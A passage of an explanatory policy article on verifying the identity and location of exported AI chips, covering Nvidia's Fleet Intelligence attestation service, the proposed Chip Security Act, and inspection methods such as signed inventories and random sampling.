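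Nvidia would first need to use factory records to match each GPU's certificate to the server or board it was sold in, because invoices usually identify only the server or board. Nvidia might also object that a full list would reveal how many chips it makes, but it could keep that number from competitors by giving the list only to the government.

A government that didn't trust Nvidia could ask it to publish a hash of each certificate when it ships the chip. If a chip later turned up with a valid certificate whose hash was missing, that would show the list was incomplete. Nvidia also couldn't secretly add backdated certificates for chips that don't exist. The number of hashes would still reveal the number of chips.

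### What has happened to Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia's plan to offer the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves became public in December 2025. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell, whose attestation is stronger, and was studying what it could do for older generations. In May 2026 it made the service generally available for free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. The service still doesn't attest Hopper chips, so for them it is more like a list of unsigned identifiers than a certificate registry.

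According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a customer enrols a server by creating an enrolment token, installing a small program called an agent, and running a command that connects it to Nvidia. The machine appears in the customer's inventory within about five minutes. From then on, the agent collects signed evidence from each supported GPU and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or at the customer's request.

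The location record is much weaker than the identity check. A new machine appears as "Unassigned", and the customer then manually assigns it to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. Nothing in that step would stop a customer from listing a server in Shenzhen under Malaysia.

Nvidia apparently has a second source of information. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is at an authorised site. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not neighbouring data centres from each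 other.

Locating a chip to within even 20 miles takes precise timing, because light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. If the time the chip needs to sign an answer varies by ten milliseconds, the uncertainty in its location grows to about 1,500 kilometres. Timing also can't show who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting a GPU in Malaysia.

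In November 2026, the service became mandatory for some customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region must now join before they can become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia wants them to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

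Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips it will cover, and did not explain what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit.

The requirement may still work, because cloud companies want more chips, and the world's computing capacity is growing so fast that few of them could stop buying without falling behind. Since November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new rules will slow business with honest customers. But he told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. A government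 could go further and make registration a condition of the licence.

The service falls short as a basis for a public registry because Nvidia runs it and decides what counts as a pass. It also keeps data for 365 days by default, a period the customer can change, whereas a registry should keep each chip's history for as long as the chip exists.

The agent is open source, so an independent registry could reuse it. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent can write its data to local files or send it to any server that accepts a common monitoring format. If those exports include the GPUs' signed evidence, owners could report to a government directly. The government would still need some help from Nvidia. Even Intel's attestation service, which can check Nvidia GPUs with its own verifier, gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

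### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and supporters are now trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

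The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether somebody has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". It does not have to be a signature. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the department could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits. Newsroom America also lists "company attestations", which presumably means written statements by companies, not signed reports from chips.

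So the Act could become law without producing a certificate registry. An official could satisfy it with an audit that compares serial numbers on stickers. Prosecutors say smugglers used a hair dryer to prepare for this kind of check. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, adds that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear material.

The Act would also leave out most of the world's computing power, because it applies only to chips that go abroad, and most of the capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States. That scope makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a registry meant to show who can train the largest models would need a different law.

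Industry has given mixed signals about whether the requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that it can carry out at least the simpler kinds of check.

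Nvidia objects most firmly to remote control. It says the fleet software only observes and can't act as a back door or a kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia therefore could not switch off a GPU even if it found the chip in China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

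Chinese regulators suspect that American chips already contain back doors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. Outsiders can't fully verify this, because they can read the agent's source code but not most of the GPU's firmware, which only Nvidia can sign.

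A chip signs an answer with its identity key only when somebody with access asks for one, so the key alone does not let anyone track the chip or shut it down. A registry could work entirely through site visits, with no outgoing connection from the data centre. That should be easier for China to accept than location signals, though Chinese officials would still have to trust closed American firmware.

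### When a chip does not answer

A smuggler will not install Nvidia's agent, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a remote challenge. The registry's operator therefore can't tell from a missing response whether the chip is in China, in a repair shop, or behind a broken network cable.

A theft could easily go unnoticed among chips that are offline for ordinary reasons. If 2% of a company's 50,000 chips are out of service on a typical day, 1,000 fail to respond, and another 100 missing would hardly stand out. The registry can deal with this by tracking individual chips instead of totals. A chip under repair should be back within weeks. If a chip stayed offline past a fixed period, the owner would have to produce it, prove that it was scrapped, or name the buyer.

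This works only for enrolled chips. If a smuggler diverts a chip on its way from the factory, nobody will notice it stop responding, because it never started. Only the maker's list would show that it was missing.

Researchers have extracted signing keys from some server processors, so a valid signature is strong evidence of a device's identity but not proof.

### Substitutes for chips without a usable identity

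A registry has to identify Amazon's Trainium chips, older TPUs, most AMD GPUs and Nvidia's A100s by something other than a key in the accelerator. Most of the alternatives identify a neighbouring part, which stays behind when the accelerator is moved.

| Substitute | What it identifies | Does it still hold if the accelerator moves to another machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fixed to a single accelerator card | The card | Yes, if the whole card moves |
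| Controller on an eight-GPU board | The board, or only a removable management card | No, if someone unplugs the GPU |
| Certificate in a network card | The network card | No |
| Certificate in a switch | The switch | No, unless the switch and GPU share a board that moves whole |
| TPM in the host server | The TPM, and usually the server's motherboard | No |
| Cloud company's signed inventory | Whatever the company has listed | Only once the company updates the list |
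| Physical inspection | The unit in front of the inspector, if its label is genuine | No, until an inspector finds it again |

A controller on a single card is the best hardware substitute, since few owners would bother to move a GPU chip from one card to another. But the controller needs its own public root certificate, and the controller on some A100 cards appears not to have one.

Network cards and switches are more useful for estimating the size of a cluster than for identifying its chips. Nvidia's attestation tool can check switches as well as GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Command Reference*. A standard eight-GPU Hopper server has four switches, so an inspector who verified 400 switches would expect about 800 GPUs. An owner who had declared only 500 would need to explain the difference. The method can't show that all 800 GPUs are present, because the switches still respond after someone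 has removed the GPUs.

A TPM in the host server can make unsigned serial numbers harder to fake. It records what software the server started, so an inspector could ask the owner to boot a clean disk image and then confirm that the server used it. The owner could still rewrite the serial number stored on each card.

Cloud companies could sign inventories of their accelerators today. The signature would prove which company issued the inventory and that nobody has altered it since, but the inventory itself may be false. Google's Titan and Amazon's Nitro systems could make those companies' records more accurate, but not easier for outsiders to check.

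A signed inventory is still useful because it commits the company to specific numbers before an inspector arrives. Officials can compare it with the maker's sales, the building's electricity use and the company's accounts, and a company that signs a false one may face legal penalties. Signed inventories suit Amazon and Google particularly well, since they own most of the capacity that has no accepted identity and would have a lot to lose by signing a false one.

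Inspectors can test an inventory by sampling. If a fraction $f$ of the listed chips is missing and the inspector picks $n$ entries at random from a large site, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Checking a small random sample of chips would probably reveal a large diversion but miss a small one. If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 10 chips out of 10,000 are missing, the chance falls to about 6%.

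The formula also assumes the inspector can recognise a missing chip. A substitute for a certified chip fails the inspector's challenge, but the owner of an unsigned chip could put a copied label on a spare or borrow chips from another site for the day. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing the site at the last minute, visiting several sites at once, and putting tamper-evident seals on the accelerators they have checked. They should also run a demanding job on all the chips together, which would expose dummy servers.

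Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Site visits are the only method of these that works for every maker's chips, old or new, but they require the owner's permission or a law that allows them without it.
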